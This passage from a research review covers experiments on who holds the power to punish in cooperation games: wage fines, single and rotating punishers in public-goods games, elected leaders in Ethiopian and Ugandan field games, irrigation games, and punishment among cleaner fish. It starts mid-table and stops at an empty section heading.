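| Weak, set in secret | 0.88 | 47.1 | 78 | 61 | 140 |
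| Strong, announced | 1.30 | 36.0 | 102 | 45 | 147 |
| Strong, set in secret | 0.91 | 35.4 | 90 | 46 | 137 |
| Strong, chosen after seeing effort | 1.12 | 50.0 | 82 | 60 | 142 |

Over all rounds, only weak, announced fines made a clear difference to effort compared with the game without fines, cutting it by almost half. Strong, announced fines produced the most effort, but the increase over all rounds could be due to chance (p = 0.19). It is statistically significant only when each player's first turn in a role is excluded (p = 0.034), so employers seem to have needed practice before their fines worked.

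Part of the reason is that many employers set fines badly. They sometimes fined the effort level they should have encouraged. With strong, announced punishment, the share of employers who fined an effort of 2 heavily enough to discourage it fell from 47% in their first turn to 14% in their fifth. With weak punishment, only 37% of the announced fines gave a selfish worker any reason to make an effort.

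Employers also cut wages when they could announce fines, by about a third when the fines were weak. Workers put in roughly 0.02 more units of effort for each extra point of wage, so a 16-point cut accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.47 units of lost effort. At the same wage, workers put in about as much effort under weak fines as under none. Aquino and colleagues found little spite, which in this game means accepting a fine to hurt the employer. Workers chose less effort than would have earned them the most in 21 of 180 cases with weak, announced fines and 14 of 180 with strong ones.

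Strong, announced fines mainly redistributed money. Compared with the game without fines, the employer gained 18 points and the worker lost 18. Extra effort created some value, but punishment used up most of it. By the players' final turn in each role, the joint payoff was about 16 points higher than without fines, so a longer experiment might have produced an overall gain. Workers would not necessarily have shared in it, since they could not refuse a low wage or leave, unlike the players in some experimental labour markets.

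### What the threat replaces

These results suggest that the threat of a fine can reduce cooperation in two ways. The strong player may become less generous because the fine seems to make generosity unnecessary, and the weak player may stop cooperating out of goodwill. The fine then has to be large and predictable enough to make up for both losses. The three main experiments support different parts of this explanation.

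The strong player became less generous only in the employment game. In Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment, investors with access to a fine sent 7.4 units on average, compared with 6.5 for those without. In Houser's, investors sent about $5.70 whether or not they knew about fines. The games' payoffs probably explain this difference. Money sent in a trust game triples, so an investor who sends less gives up possible gains. A wage only moves money from one player to the other, and even where workers responded most, a raise of 10 points brought back only about 8.4 points in extra effort. A fine gave employers another way to get effort, so they could stop paying higher wages at a loss.

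The evidence for lost goodwill is mixed. Fehr and Rockenbach found the largest drop, but their investors chose whether to threaten a fine. Houser and colleagues, who assigned some threats at random, found that investors received no less on average when they backed a fair request with a fine. Calculation did replace goodwill, but this hurt investors mainly when they requested a lot. In the employment game, workers gave 1.06 units of effort without fines, all of it voluntary. With strong, announced fines, they gave 1.30 units, but selfish workers would have averaged about 1.0, so only about 0.3 units were voluntary. Lower wages may explain much of this decline, so it is not clear that the threat itself destroyed workers' goodwill.

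The size of the fine mattered in both experiments that can test it. Effort with announced fines was more than twice as high when punishment was strong, and Houser's trustees complied far more often when the fine was large relative to the request. Fine size could also explain Fehr and Rockenbach's result on greedy demands. Their fine was always four units, so it was a weaker incentive when the investor asked for more. Trustees may have refused because the demand was unfair, because paying the fine was cheaper than complying, or both.

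Only Aquino and colleagues tested whether knowing the fine in advance affects effort, since trustees in the other two experiments always knew it. With strong punishment, average effort was 1.30 when employers announced the fines and 0.91 when they set them in secret. Employers also chose smaller fines for low effort when they set them in secret. Yet groups in public-goods games often cooperate more when members can punish after seeing what others contributed. Aquino and colleagues suggest that the number of punishers explains this, since a free rider in a group of four may face fines from three people. If three employers had each imposed the average secret fine, a worker who made no effort would have lost about 22 points, more than the 18 points that full effort cost.

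## Public-goods groups in which one member punishes with more force

Experimenters have studied public-goods groups in which one member's punishment is more effective than the others', and groups in which only one member can punish. They compare both with groups in which everyone can punish equally hard.

### What equal punishment achieves

Fehr and Gächter published two versions of their public-goods game with punishment, in 2000 and 2002. *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, an experiment at the University of Trento with sessions between 2009 and 2016, repeats the first. After contributing, each player can give every other member up to ten points, and each point takes away 10% of what that member has just earned. One point costs the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. If the target has earned 30 tokens, one point removes 3 tokens for the 1 spent, an effectiveness of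 1:3, but ten points remove 30 for the 30 spent, an effectiveness of only 1:1. In the 2002 version, every point costs the same and does the same damage, which makes effectiveness easier to vary. In both versions, players do not learn who punished them, so they cannot direct retaliation at the punisher.

Equal punishment can keep a group cooperating. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) had groups of three play a ten-round game. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point in the shared account paid each member half a point. Players who could not punish contributed 4.21 points on average, and 2.23 in the last five rounds. Players who could spend one point to take three from another member contributed 16.22 on average, with no decline over time. Across all groups, however, punishment did not significantly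 raise earnings. Earnings rose over time with punishment and fell without it, so a longer game might have shown a gain.

In Trento, players with equal power to punish contributed an average of only 8.33 of their 20 tokens, not clearly more than in a version without punishment (p = 0.31). Group averages ranged from 1.64 to 18.40 tokens.

Part of this variation between experiments may come from how much damage each unit spent on punishment does. Nikiforakis and Normann varied this effectiveness in a 2008 experiment with equally powerful players. According to a summary by Nikiforakis and colleagues, contributions and joint payoffs rose steadily with effectiveness, and cooperation collapsed when effectiveness was too low. In the four-player game described at the start, the three contributors must spend 4 units each to cancel a free rider's gain if each unit spent removes 1 unit from the free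 rider, but only 1 unit each if it removes 4.

### One strong punisher and three weak ones

A group with one unusually strong punisher could cooperate more just because it has more punishing power in total. To control for this, Nikiforakis and colleagues compared groups with the same average punishment effectiveness. They tested groups of four under six sets of rules. In two, all members could punish with equal force, which was lower in one and higher in the other. In the other four, each group had one strong player and three equally weak ones, and the gap between strong and weak varied.

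Suppose every member of an equal group can spend 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3 (a ratio of 1:3), while an unequal group has one strong member at 1:6 and three weak members at 1:2, which also averages 1:3. Cancelling a free rider's gain of 12 units costs the equal group 4 units, whoever free rides. In the unequal group, it costs 2 units if the strong member punishes any of the three weak ones, but 6 if weak members punish the strong one.

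Nikiforakis and colleagues found that the unequal groups were as cooperative and efficient as equal groups whose punishments were just as effective on average. A single strong punisher therefore did not produce the extra cooperation that Axelrod's argument suggests, and the strong players' relative safety did not undermine the groups. Perhaps the distribution of power had little effect on contributions, or the advantages and dangers of concentrating it cancelled each other out.

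The strong players punished more than the weak ones, contributed similar amounts and earned more. Members share the account equally, so people who contribute the same amount earn the same before anyone punishes. The strong players' advantage must therefore have come from the punishment stage. They probably lost less to fines because everyone who could punish them was weak.

The finding on contributions changed between versions of the paper. In the 2007 working paper, strong players contributed less than weak ones. By June 2009, the abstract described their contributions as similar, as did the published version. Neither abstract gives a reason for the change. The finding that strong players did not free ride more is therefore less secure than the finding on overall cooperation, which is the same in every version.

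### A single punisher who keeps the role

The weak players in these groups could still punish the strong one, even if it cost them more. Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, took away that ability. They divided 384 participants in Bonn into groups of four, which each played 30 rounds. Every member had 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the shared account paid every member 0.5 tokens. They picked one member at random to be the punisher for the whole game.

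The punisher could deduct up to 30 tokens per round from the other members' earnings in the low-power groups and up to 120 in the high-power groups. Punishing was free, and the punisher did not receive the deducted tokens or keep any unused part of the punishment budget.

The budgets follow from the payoffs. A free rider keeps 20 tokens but gives up 10 from the shared account, for a net gain of 10. With a budget of 30, the punisher can cancel that gain for all three weak players. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 40, so a punisher with a budget of 120 can always leave all three with nothing. The low-power punisher could already deter free riding, so the extra power only allowed the punisher to do more damage.

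Hoeft and Mill also varied whether the weak players could see what the punisher contributed. In half of the groups, the weak players saw each member's contribution, and in the other half they saw only the total. They never learned how much the punisher had fined anyone else.

Hoeft and Mill measured abuse as the highest contribution among the members the punisher fined in a round, minus the punisher's own contribution. For example, a punisher who contributes 5 tokens and fines somebody who contributed 18 has abused the role by 13 tokens. This measure is narrower than antisocial punishment, which includes fining people who contributed the same as the punisher.

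Of the 96 punishers, 80 (83.3%) abused the role at least once. The averages were as follows.

| Power and contributions | Abused at least once | Share of rounds with abuse, among those who did | Amount of abuse | Punisher's contribution | Weak players' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, hidden | 88% | 61% | 7.24 | 8.29 | 15.27 |
| Low, visible | 83% | 53% | 5.76 | 9.48 | 16.62 |
| High, hidden | 83% | 77% | 8.54 | 7.51 | 16.02 |
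| High, visible | 79% | 45% | 4.03 | 12.25 | 16.87 |

Across all conditions, punishers contributed an average of 9.38 tokens and weak players 16.19 (p < 0.001). The median punisher fined even contributions of 15 tokens. In the last five rounds, 46% of the punishers who had high power and whose own contributions were hidden fined people who had contributed 19 tokens or more.

These groups cooperated a good deal, but the punisher gained more than each weak player. The average contributions imply that, before fines, a punisher earned about 39.6 tokens per round and each weak player about 32.8. Each would have earned 40 if everyone had contributed everything, so the weak players bore nearly all of the loss from incomplete cooperation.

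More power led to more abuse, but only gradually. When contributions were hidden, high-power and low-power punishers did not differ significantly in how often they abused the role (p = 0.32). However, the amount of abuse grew significantly faster with high power, by about 0.17 tokens per round compared with 0.07 with low power. Over 30 rounds, these increases add up to about 5 and 2 tokens.

When power was high, making contributions visible cut average abuse by more than half (p = 0.011), and abuse stopped growing. When power was low, the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.39), and abuse grew slightly faster with visible contributions.

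### How the weak players responded

The weak players generally gave in. They contributed more after a fine, especially a large one, and slightly less when they had not been fined. They could have resisted by keeping their tokens, which would have reduced the punisher's income too. Yet their contributions hardly depended on what the punisher contributed, even when they could see it.

One reason may be that the fines were predictable. If a punisher fined a certain contribution in one round, the chance of a fine for the same contribution in the next was 90%. Punishers mostly fined the lowest contributors and rarely fined all three weak players at once. Weak players could therefore avoid fines by contributing enough, so the threat of a fine gave them a reason to contribute even if the punisher did not contribute enough.

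In more than 30% of groups, at least one weak player contributed less than the punisher demanded. But these players could not target only the punisher, because withholding tokens also hurt the other weak players.

### Was it really abuse?

Some of what Hoeft and Mill count as abuse might have an innocent explanation. Suppose the weak players contributed 12 tokens in the last round, and the punisher wants to match them while pushing the group towards 20. The punisher might contribute 12 and fine someone who contributes 14. Hoeft and Mill's measure counts this as abuse, although the punisher intends to contribute more as soon as the others do. Such cases should disappear once the group reaches the punisher's target, but abuse grew over time in three of the four conditions. Hoeft and Mill also compared each round's fines with the punisher's contribution in the following round and got the same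 results.

Punishers might also feel that they have earned the right to contribute less because they do the monitoring, although it cost them no money in this game. Hoeft and Mill also cite a related 2019 study in which people in every role considered it inappropriate to punish others while contributing less oneself.

Because punishment was free, the result is harder to apply to punishers who have to pay. Hoeft and Mill cite experiments in which people punished about as much when punishment was free as when it was costly, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people punish less as the price rises. A punisher who paid for every fine would probably enforce a lower contribution, or enforce it less often, and so gain less from the role.

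The effect of visibility is also hard to explain. Hoeft and Mill had predicted that visibility would matter less when punishers had great power, because they would care less about how they looked. Punishers tended to contribute either everything or nothing, and among those with high power, 50% contributed everything when contributions were visible, compared with 22% when they were hidden. Hoeft and Mill suggest that very powerful people may come to see their position as a responsibility when others can watch them, while those with less power worry about losing status, but the experiment did not test this explanation. With only 24 groups in each condition, the interaction between power and visibility needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

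### Rotating the role

Hoeft and Mill argue that earlier experiments found less abuse partly because their designs left little room for it. O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009) also allowed only one member to punish, but they drew a new punisher at random in every round. In a group of four, a punisher who free rides therefore has a three in four chance of someone else holding the power to punish in the next round.

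*Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* reports that groups with a single punisher cooperated about as much as groups in which everyone could punish. They also earned more, because members did not waste money punishing the same free rider several times. Carpenter and colleagues (2012), however, let only one randomly selected member punish and found lower contributions and earnings than when everyone could. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that keeping the same punisher for ten rounds made punishment less effective.

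The Trento experiment compared several ways of choosing a punisher. Its 276 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. One version drew the punisher at random each round. In another, only the member who had contributed most could punish, with ties settled at random. A third also gave the role to the top contributor, but for four rounds at a time. In the last version, a randomly drawn member could punish anyone except the top contributor.

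| Who could punish | Average contribution | Punishers' own contribution | Share of punishment that was antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.33 | – | 19.5% |
| One random member, new each round | 8.96 | 9.05 | 30% |
| Top contributor, new each round | 13.34 | 17.23 | possible only after a tie |
| Top contributor, for four rounds | 8.82 | 9.13 | 45.2% |
| One random member, who must spare the top contributor | 7.77 | – | 48.5%* |

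*Excluding punishment by members who were top contributors themselves.

In Trento, members contributed about as much with a new random punisher each round as when everyone could punish (p = 0.58). The punishers contributed as much as the group average, whereas the permanent punishers in Bonn contributed much less than the other members. Rotation probably explains part of this difference, but the Trento punishers also had to pay for the points they assigned.

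People still punished cooperators when the role rotated. Thirty per cent of the punishment points went to members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Someone who holds the role for only one round has little opportunity to profit from a double standard but can still misuse the power. But players assigned fewer points than when everyone could punish, and they earned slightly more (p = 0.09).

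A punisher from outside the group has even less to gain, since an outsider cannot undercontribute to the shared account and receives nothing from it. Andreoni and Gee (2012) studied a version of this that they called a "hired gun". It raised cooperation and earnings at a lower cost than punishment by all members.

### Making players earn the role

Contributions were highest when only the top contributor could punish, about 50% above those in groups with a randomly chosen punisher (p = 0.02). This rule directly limits abuse, because nobody can punish someone who contributed more. It also gives members a clearer reason to contribute, because only the highest contributor can fine the second-highest, while a randomly chosen punisher might have contributed nothing.

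However, the groups did not earn significantly more than those with a random punisher (p = 0.41). They contributed more but also spent and lost more through punishment. They did earn more than groups in which everyone could punish (p = 0.03).

Top contributors behaved differently when they kept the role of punisher for four rounds, contributing 18.27 tokens in the round that decided who would punish but only 6.02 in the other three. The whole group's average contribution fell from 13.09 to 7.39. Almost half of the punishment in these groups was antisocial, even though every punisher had won the role by contributing the most.

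When players tied for top contributor, a draw decided who became the punisher. The losers had contributed as much as the winner but could still be punished. In the three later rounds, they contributed 5.67 tokens more than members who had not been top contributors, while punishers contributed only 0.07 more. This suggests that immunity from punishment made people contribute less, rather than that the competition attracted only free riders. However, the comparison is not fully random, because some punishers won without a draw.

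People may have competed for the role because they wanted to help the group, avoid punishment or punish others. Contributions dropped after the deciding round, which counts against a general wish to help. Protection from punishment does not seem to explain the competition on its own either. When the top contributor was safe but gained no power to punish, contributions averaged 7.77 tokens, no more than with an ordinary punisher chosen at random. *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* therefore concludes that a wish to punish played a part.

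This conclusion depends on ruling out the other explanations one at a time, but the rules also differed in who could punish a member who contributed a lot without being the top contributor. When only the top contributor could punish, nobody who had contributed less than such a member could punish them. Under the rule that protected only the top contributor, a free rider who won the draw could still punish the second-highest contributor. Some people may have contributed less because their contribution no longer protected them from lower contributors, whether or not they wanted to punish anyone.

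### When members disagree about what is fair

In all these experiments, members had the same endowment and the same benefit from the shared account, so equal contributions were an obvious standard. Reuben and Riedl studied groups where the standard was less clear. Everyone could punish at 1:3, but in three of their four kinds of group one member had an advantage. In two of these, this "high" player received 40 points instead of 20, and in one of the two could contribute more than 20. In the third, the high player received 0.75 points instead of 0.5 for every point in the shared account.

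Reuben and Riedl first asked 225 students who were not in the game how much each group member should contribute. For equal groups, 59% thought everybody should contribute as much as possible. The share fell to 50% when the richer member could contribute no more than the others, 39% when that member could contribute up to 40, and 31% when one member benefited more from the group account.

The students disagreed most about groups with unequal benefits. When one member contributed less than the maximum, 29% of answers followed a rule that equalised earnings, 24% followed one that set contributions in proportion to benefits, and 16% followed one that required equal contributions. Most of the other answers fitted none of the rules that Reuben and Riedl considered.

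Another 210 people played the game for ten rounds. The average contributions were:

| Group | Ordinary players, no punishment | High player, no punishment | Ordinary players, punishment | High player, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4.21 | – | 16.22 | – |
| One richer, limit of 20 for all | 6.81 | 9.41 | 15.68 | 15.32 |
| One richer, may contribute up to 40 | 7.48 | 9.05 | 15.39 | 28.31 |
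| One benefits more | 8.63 | 9.87 | 12.21 | 14.59 |

Punishment raised contributions in every kind of group, but it raised them least in groups with unequal benefits, where the increase among ordinary players was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.074).

To find out which rules people were enforcing, Reuben and Riedl examined how much player i punished player j for different combinations of contributions. They assumed that i compared the two contributions using

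(1 − μ)cⱼ − μcᵢ,

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the contributions and μ describes the rule. The expression is zero when j contributes exactly what the rule demands, which is μ/(1 − μ) times i's contribution. A value of 0.5 therefore means equal contributions. Reuben and Riedl looked for the values of μ that best explained the punishment, while also allowing for players who punished any contribution below the maximum. They concentrated on groups that had not reached full cooperation in at least half of the rounds, because in fully cooperating groups several rules lead to the same behaviour.

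When the richer member could contribute up to 40 points, ordinary players punished that member as if he or she owed about 2.2 times their own contribution (μ = 0.69). The richer member punished them as if they owed a little over half of the richer member's contribution (μ = 0.36). Both sides therefore enforced roughly the same rule, that contributions should be proportional to wealth. When nobody could contribute more than 20 points, they agreed on equal contributions, even though this left the richer member better off.

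When players benefited unequally from the public good, they enforced different rules. The high player demanded equal contributions, while the ordinary players demanded that the high player contribute twice as much as they did. Each rule improved the enforcing side's earnings relative to the other side's. If all three contribute 20 points, the high player earns 45 and the others 30 each. If the high player contributes 20 and the others 10 each, everyone earns 30. The second outcome is more equal, but the ordinary players earn no more and the joint payoff falls from 105 to 90.

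The evidence for this disagreement is fairly weak. Only six of the ten groups with unequal benefits fell short of full cooperation often enough to enter the main calculation. When Reuben and Riedl included all ten, the rule that ordinary players enforced moved closer to equal contributions. However, they cite two other experiments that support the general point. In their own earlier study, players with low benefits were reluctant to contribute more after a punishment. In a 2012 experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues, groups with unequal benefits earned less than equal groups because members retaliated when punished.

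Everyone in Reuben and Riedl's groups could punish equally hard, so neither side had an obvious advantage in enforcing its rule. With a single punisher, the group would probably follow whichever rule that person preferred. Visible contributions might then do less to restrain the punisher, because the others could see that the punisher had contributed less but might not agree on whether that was unfair.

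## Field experiments with leaders, monitors and upstream farmers

The single punishers in Bonn were chosen at random and punished strangers. Researchers have also run games about shared resources in villages in Africa, Asia and Latin America, often with people who manage a forest or run a cooperative together. The powerful player in these games may be a real leader, the winner of an election, or the person who gets the water first.

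### Forest leaders in Ethiopia

In 2000, the Ethiopian government and the German development agency GIZ started a programme against deforestation in the Bale Mountains. By 2005 it had set up about 50 groups of forest users, each with the exclusive right to manage one area of forest. The programme judges each group by the number of "potential crop trees" per hectare, an established measure of forest quality (Kosfeld 2019, *The Role of Leaders in Inducing and Maintaining Cooperation*). In the first count, groups had between 13 and 162 of these trees per hectare, with an average of 67.

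Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld first looked for an explanation in the members' own behaviour. In an experiment published in 2010, more than 600 members played a public-goods game in pairs. Each player had 6 birr, and every birr contributed paid each player 0.75 birr. Players also stated how much they would give for each amount their partner might give. About 45% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when their partner gave more, and about 11% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever their partner did. An extra 10% of conditional cooperators in a group was associated with about five more trees per hectare, and an extra 10% of free riders with about seven fewer.

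Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, had the groups' real leaders watch members play a social dilemma and punish them as third parties. All the leaders faced the same situation, but they punished in very different ways. Some used punishment to promote equality and efficiency, and their groups had forests in relatively good condition, while the groups of others, who punished indiscriminately, had relatively poor forests.

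It makes sense that indiscriminate punishment would do little to help a forest, because contributing does not protect anyone from being punished. Kosfeld points out that conditional cooperators may also stop contributing if a leader lets free riders off. They may do the same if the leader punishes cooperators.

The link between leaders and forests is a correlation, because Kosfeld and Rustagi did not decide who led which group. All the leaders faced the same situation in the experiment, so differences in how members behaved in the game cannot explain why leaders punished differently. But the experiment does not show how they came to punish as they did. A leader may punish harshly after years of dealing with members who cut trees they should have left. The groups also elect their leaders, so a group with many conditional cooperators might choose a fair-minded leader and would probably have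 looked after its forest whoever led it. This is a serious possibility because, in the 2010 results, the mix of members was itself related to the state of the forest.

### Elected monitors in Uganda

To find out what a leader's position contributes, experimenters need to control how groups get their leaders. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, did this with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. The farmers played a public-goods game in which one monitor could punish the others. Some groups elected the monitor, and others got one by lottery.

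Central punishment raised the farmers' contributions, though *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found that a single punisher in the laboratory does not always do so. The farmers also responded more strongly to an elected monitor than to a randomly chosen one. A second article on these communities, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri 2012), likewise reports that farmers who elected their leader contributed more than those whose leader was chosen by lottery.

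The monitors in Uganda did not contribute to the shared account or receive anything from it. Their earnings depended only on their own decisions to punish, so unlike the punishers in Bonn, they could not profit from other people's contributions. The Ugandan experiment therefore could not test whether an election stops a punisher from exploiting the group, although it does show that people obey an elected punisher more readily.

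An election might raise contributions in two ways. Voters may pick a leader who punishes more sensibly than one chosen by lottery would, in which case the benefit depends on how well the group chooses. Or they may contribute more under a leader they consider legitimate, even if that leader does nothing different. The vote itself would then make the leader's power more effective.

### What changed when forest users could vote

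A forest game in another part of Ethiopia, played by 85 members of community forests in the Chilimo-Gaji area, about 100 km from Addis Ababa, provides some evidence on this. Groups of five started with 101 trees, and each member could cut up to ten per round while the forest was large enough. The number of remaining trees grew by 10% each round, and the members shared the value of any trees left at the end. Each player earned 18 birr over ten rounds if everybody cut two trees per round, but 10.2 birr if everybody cut as much as possible, which used up the forest in three rounds.

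After ten rounds, each group played again with a new forest and the advice to cut only two trees each. Groups could also have a penalty, under which one randomly chosen member per round would be inspected and lose two trees for every tree cut above two. In some groups a leader decided whether to adopt this penalty, in others the members voted on it, and in others the experimenters decided. The leaders cut trees like everyone else and could not fine anyone themselves.

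| Who decided on the penalty | Groups | Change in harvest from the first game | Choices that kept to two trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader the group elected | 5 | −39% | 68% |
| A leader picked by lot | 3 | +16% (could be chance) | 45% |
| The members, by vote | 4 | −39% | 65% |
| The experimenters | 5 | significant increase | 55% |

*Harvest is measured as a share of the most that a player could cut in that round.*

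The penalty was too weak to explain these differences. With a one in five chance of inspection, a player lost an average of 0.4 trees for each extra tree cut, so a selfish player would still cut it. Groups that chose the penalty did no better than the few that voted it down or whose leader rejected it. Where the experimenters decided, the two groups without a penalty cut fewer trees than those with one.

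Six of the eight leaders cut a smaller share of the permitted maximum after they took the position, with no clear difference between elected leaders and those picked by lot (p = 0.10). The other members kept to two trees in 58% of cases under an elected leader and 36% under a leader picked by lot. Compared with the first game, they cut significantly less under elected leaders and significantly more under leaders picked by lot. This supports the second explanation for the Ugandan result, that people cooperate more with a leader they consider legitimate.

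With only eight leaders, however, a real difference in their behaviour could easily go unnoticed. The groups that later got a leader by lot had also cut more trees in the first game, mainly because of two members. The main results hold without those two, but three groups are a small sample from which to generalise about people under unelected leaders.

A direct vote worked about as well as an elected leader. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a say in the decision, not from giving one person the power to decide. Giving one person that power may also be risky, because leaders who persuade others to take less can take more themselves. Researchers who let players talk during field experiments have described outspoken community leaders doing this, but only as anecdotes.

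### Upstream and downstream

Farmers at the top of an irrigation canal have power over the others even without election or punishment, because they take water first and the farmers below them get what is left. But a few farmers at the top may not be able to maintain the canal by themselves.

Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, turned irrigation into a game for groups of five. They ran it with 24 groups in six villages in Colombia and Thailand and with eight groups of students in Bogotá and Bangkok. Each player drew a position from A, at the top of the canal, to E, at the bottom, and kept it for ten rounds. In each round, each player got 10 tokens and decided how many to invest in the canal. The total invested determined how much water was available. Player A took as much water as he or she wanted, then B took from what was left, and so on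 down to E. A unit of water was worth as much as a token.

The table shows how much water the group's investment produced. The joint payoff assumes the lowest investment in each range and that the players use all the water.

| Tokens invested by the group | Water | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 50 |
| 11–15 | 5 | 44 |
| 16–20 | 20 | 54 |
| 21–25 | 40 | 69 |
| 26–30 | 60 | 84 |
| 31–35 | 75 | 94 |
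| 36–40 | 85 | 99 |
| 41–45 | 95 | 104 |
| 46–50 | 100 | 104 |

If all players care only about money, A takes all the water, so nobody below A invests. A's 10 tokens alone are too few to produce any water, so everyone ends with 10. The weak players have power because they can refuse to invest, which reduces A's income to what A would earn without a canal. But, like the weak players in Bonn, they can't aim the refusal at one person, because it also deprives the other downstream players of water.

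In the first ten rounds, players earned an average of 14.40 per round, about two-fifths of the way from the 10 that selfish players would earn to the 20.8 that full cooperation would bring. Players in all five positions invested similar amounts, but those at the top took much more water. On average, E put more into the canal than he or she got out, and would have earned more by keeping the tokens.

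*Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compares laboratory sessions at Arizona State University with sessions in Thai and Colombian villages. It describes the upstream players as "stationary bandits", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. A stationary bandit stays and lives off the same people, so he leaves them enough to keep producing, unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on.

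### Did the downstream players retaliate?

The evidence for retaliation is that groups invested less after A had taken a large share of the water. They invested 22.55 tokens on average in the round after A took 20% or less, and 17.71 after A took 50% or more. According to the table, these investments produce 40 and 20 units of water, so at the same shares a modest A would get at most 8 units and a greedy A at least 10. On these averages, the greedy A still does slightly better, but the group's joint payoff falls from about 67 to 52, close to what it would earn with no canal.

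Both averages are below the 24.7 tokens that groups invested per round over the whole session, so investment must have been higher after rounds in which A took between a fifth and a half. This is roughly what one would expect if downstream players tolerate a moderate advantage and withdraw only when A takes most of the water.

However, low investment can also cause unequal shares. When there was little water, players took a larger part of it, and groups that invested little in one round tended to do so again in the next. When Janssen and colleagues controlled for the previous round's investment in a regression, unequal shares of water in the first ten rounds had no statistically significant effect on what the group invested next. A clear effect appeared only in the second ten rounds, after the groups had chosen new rules. The first ten rounds therefore give weaker evidence of retaliation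 than the simple comparison suggests.

### Voting to share the water

After ten rounds, the players voted on how to share the water. They could draw a new order at random each round, rotate the positions, or give each player a quota of 20%. Of the 32 groups, 22 chose rotation, seven chose the quota and three chose the random order. Average earnings then fell from 14.40 to 13.32 per round, although players who had started at the bottom now got more.

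Rotation caused most of the loss. Players knew when they would be upstream. They invested more in the rounds when they would go first and took most of the water, then invested less when they were further down. Inequality within each round grew, and total investment fell. A player who is always upstream has a reason to look after the people downstream, because their investment will help supply that player's water in the next round. A player who goes first only once every five rounds has much less to lose by emptying the canal. Rotating the power to punish seemed to limit its abuse in the laboratory, but rotating first access to the water gave each player a chance to exploit it.

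Under the quota, each round had a one in six chance of an inspection, decided by a die, and anyone caught taking too much paid back the excess plus six units. A selfish player would still gain on average by exceeding the quota by more than 1.2 units, yet shares became more equal over time. As in the Ethiopian forest game, players seem to have followed a rule they had voted for even though the penalty was weak. When A took half the water or more, the group invested only 14.8 tokens in the next round, compared with 26.9 when A took no more than 20%. Breaking an agreed rule may provoke more anger than using an advantage nobody has forbidden. This comparison needs caution, however, because A took half or more in only ten rounds, and the reported total of 108 rounds is more than the 70 that seven groups could have played.

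### How the field differs from the laboratory

The stakes in the village games were substantial. The irrigation game lasted about three hours and typically paid as much as one or two days of labour. Downstream villagers gave up real income when they invested in a canal that mostly served others, whereas players in the 1960 trucking game competed for imaginary money. Kosfeld and Rustagi's study goes further by linking behaviour in a game to a resource that people depend on, but it did not control who led whom.

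Legitimacy is harder to produce in a laboratory, where the experimenters usually decide who has power. The Ugandan and Ethiopian results suggest that legitimacy matters, because groups cooperated more when they had filled the same position by vote. Laboratory experiments with randomly chosen punishers may therefore underestimate both how well people respond to an authority they accept and how much abuse they would tolerate from one. None of these field games gave an elected leader both a share in the group's earnings and the power to punish, the combination that led to abuse in Bonn.

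Villagers must also go on living together after the game. About two-thirds of those in the irrigation experiment had always lived in their village. Participants knew who was in their group, but they could not talk during the game and saw only the group's results, not individual decisions. This made it difficult to retaliate afterwards, though habits from village life could still affect how people played.

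The students, who played by the same instructions, invested about as much as villagers (p = 0.33). Country made more difference. Thai participants invested an average of 5.8 tokens per round and Colombians 4.0, counting villagers and students together. But students used their position more when taking water. A student in position A took a share about 29 percentage points larger than a villager did, after adjusting for other differences such as sex and trust in the community. In positions B and C, the gap was about 20 points.

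At the bottom of the canal, where no other player could use what was left, students took all the remaining water in the first ten rounds. Villagers left 27% of it, even though they had already received less than they had invested. When the researchers asked why, some villagers said that there are always people further downstream, or that the trees and birds might need the last drops. They may have wanted to make a good impression, and the game's irrigation story may have encouraged such answers. Students are also younger and better educated than the villagers, so the villagers' shared future may not explain the gap. Still, the villagers gave up money to follow a norm that the game's payoffs did not reward.

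## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas between strong and weak punishers

In a pair, unlike in most of the group games, each player knows who imposed a fine and can punish that person in return. But biologists have suggested that weaker individuals dare not retaliate, and so start to cooperate when stronger ones punish them for cheating.

### Punishment among fish

The best-known example is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger "client" fish. Cleaners prefer the client's mucus to its parasites, but a client that gets bitten tends to leave. When a male and a female clean a client together, the one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the client if it leaves, so the pair face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010) found that males punish females that cheat, and that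 the females then cooperate more and the males get more food.

The same biologists tested the effect of the threat in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012). They replaced the client with a plastic plate that held fish flakes and the prawn that cleaners prefer, and removed the plate as soon as either fish ate prawn. Females ate fewer flakes for each piece of prawn when a transparent partition stopped the male from chasing them. The harder a male chased a female for cheating, the less likely she was to cheat again a minute later, but this effect was gone after 30 to 60 minutes. Females do not punish males, which are larger.

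Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023), in *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*, found something similar in 17 groups of cichlids, fish whose smaller group members help a breeding pair look after its eggs. When the researchers kept a helper away from the eggs for half an hour, the breeders attacked it more often. The helper then spent more time fanning the eggs, which is tiring, if the breeders could still reach it, but not if it could only see them through clear plastic.

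### Equal players who can punish

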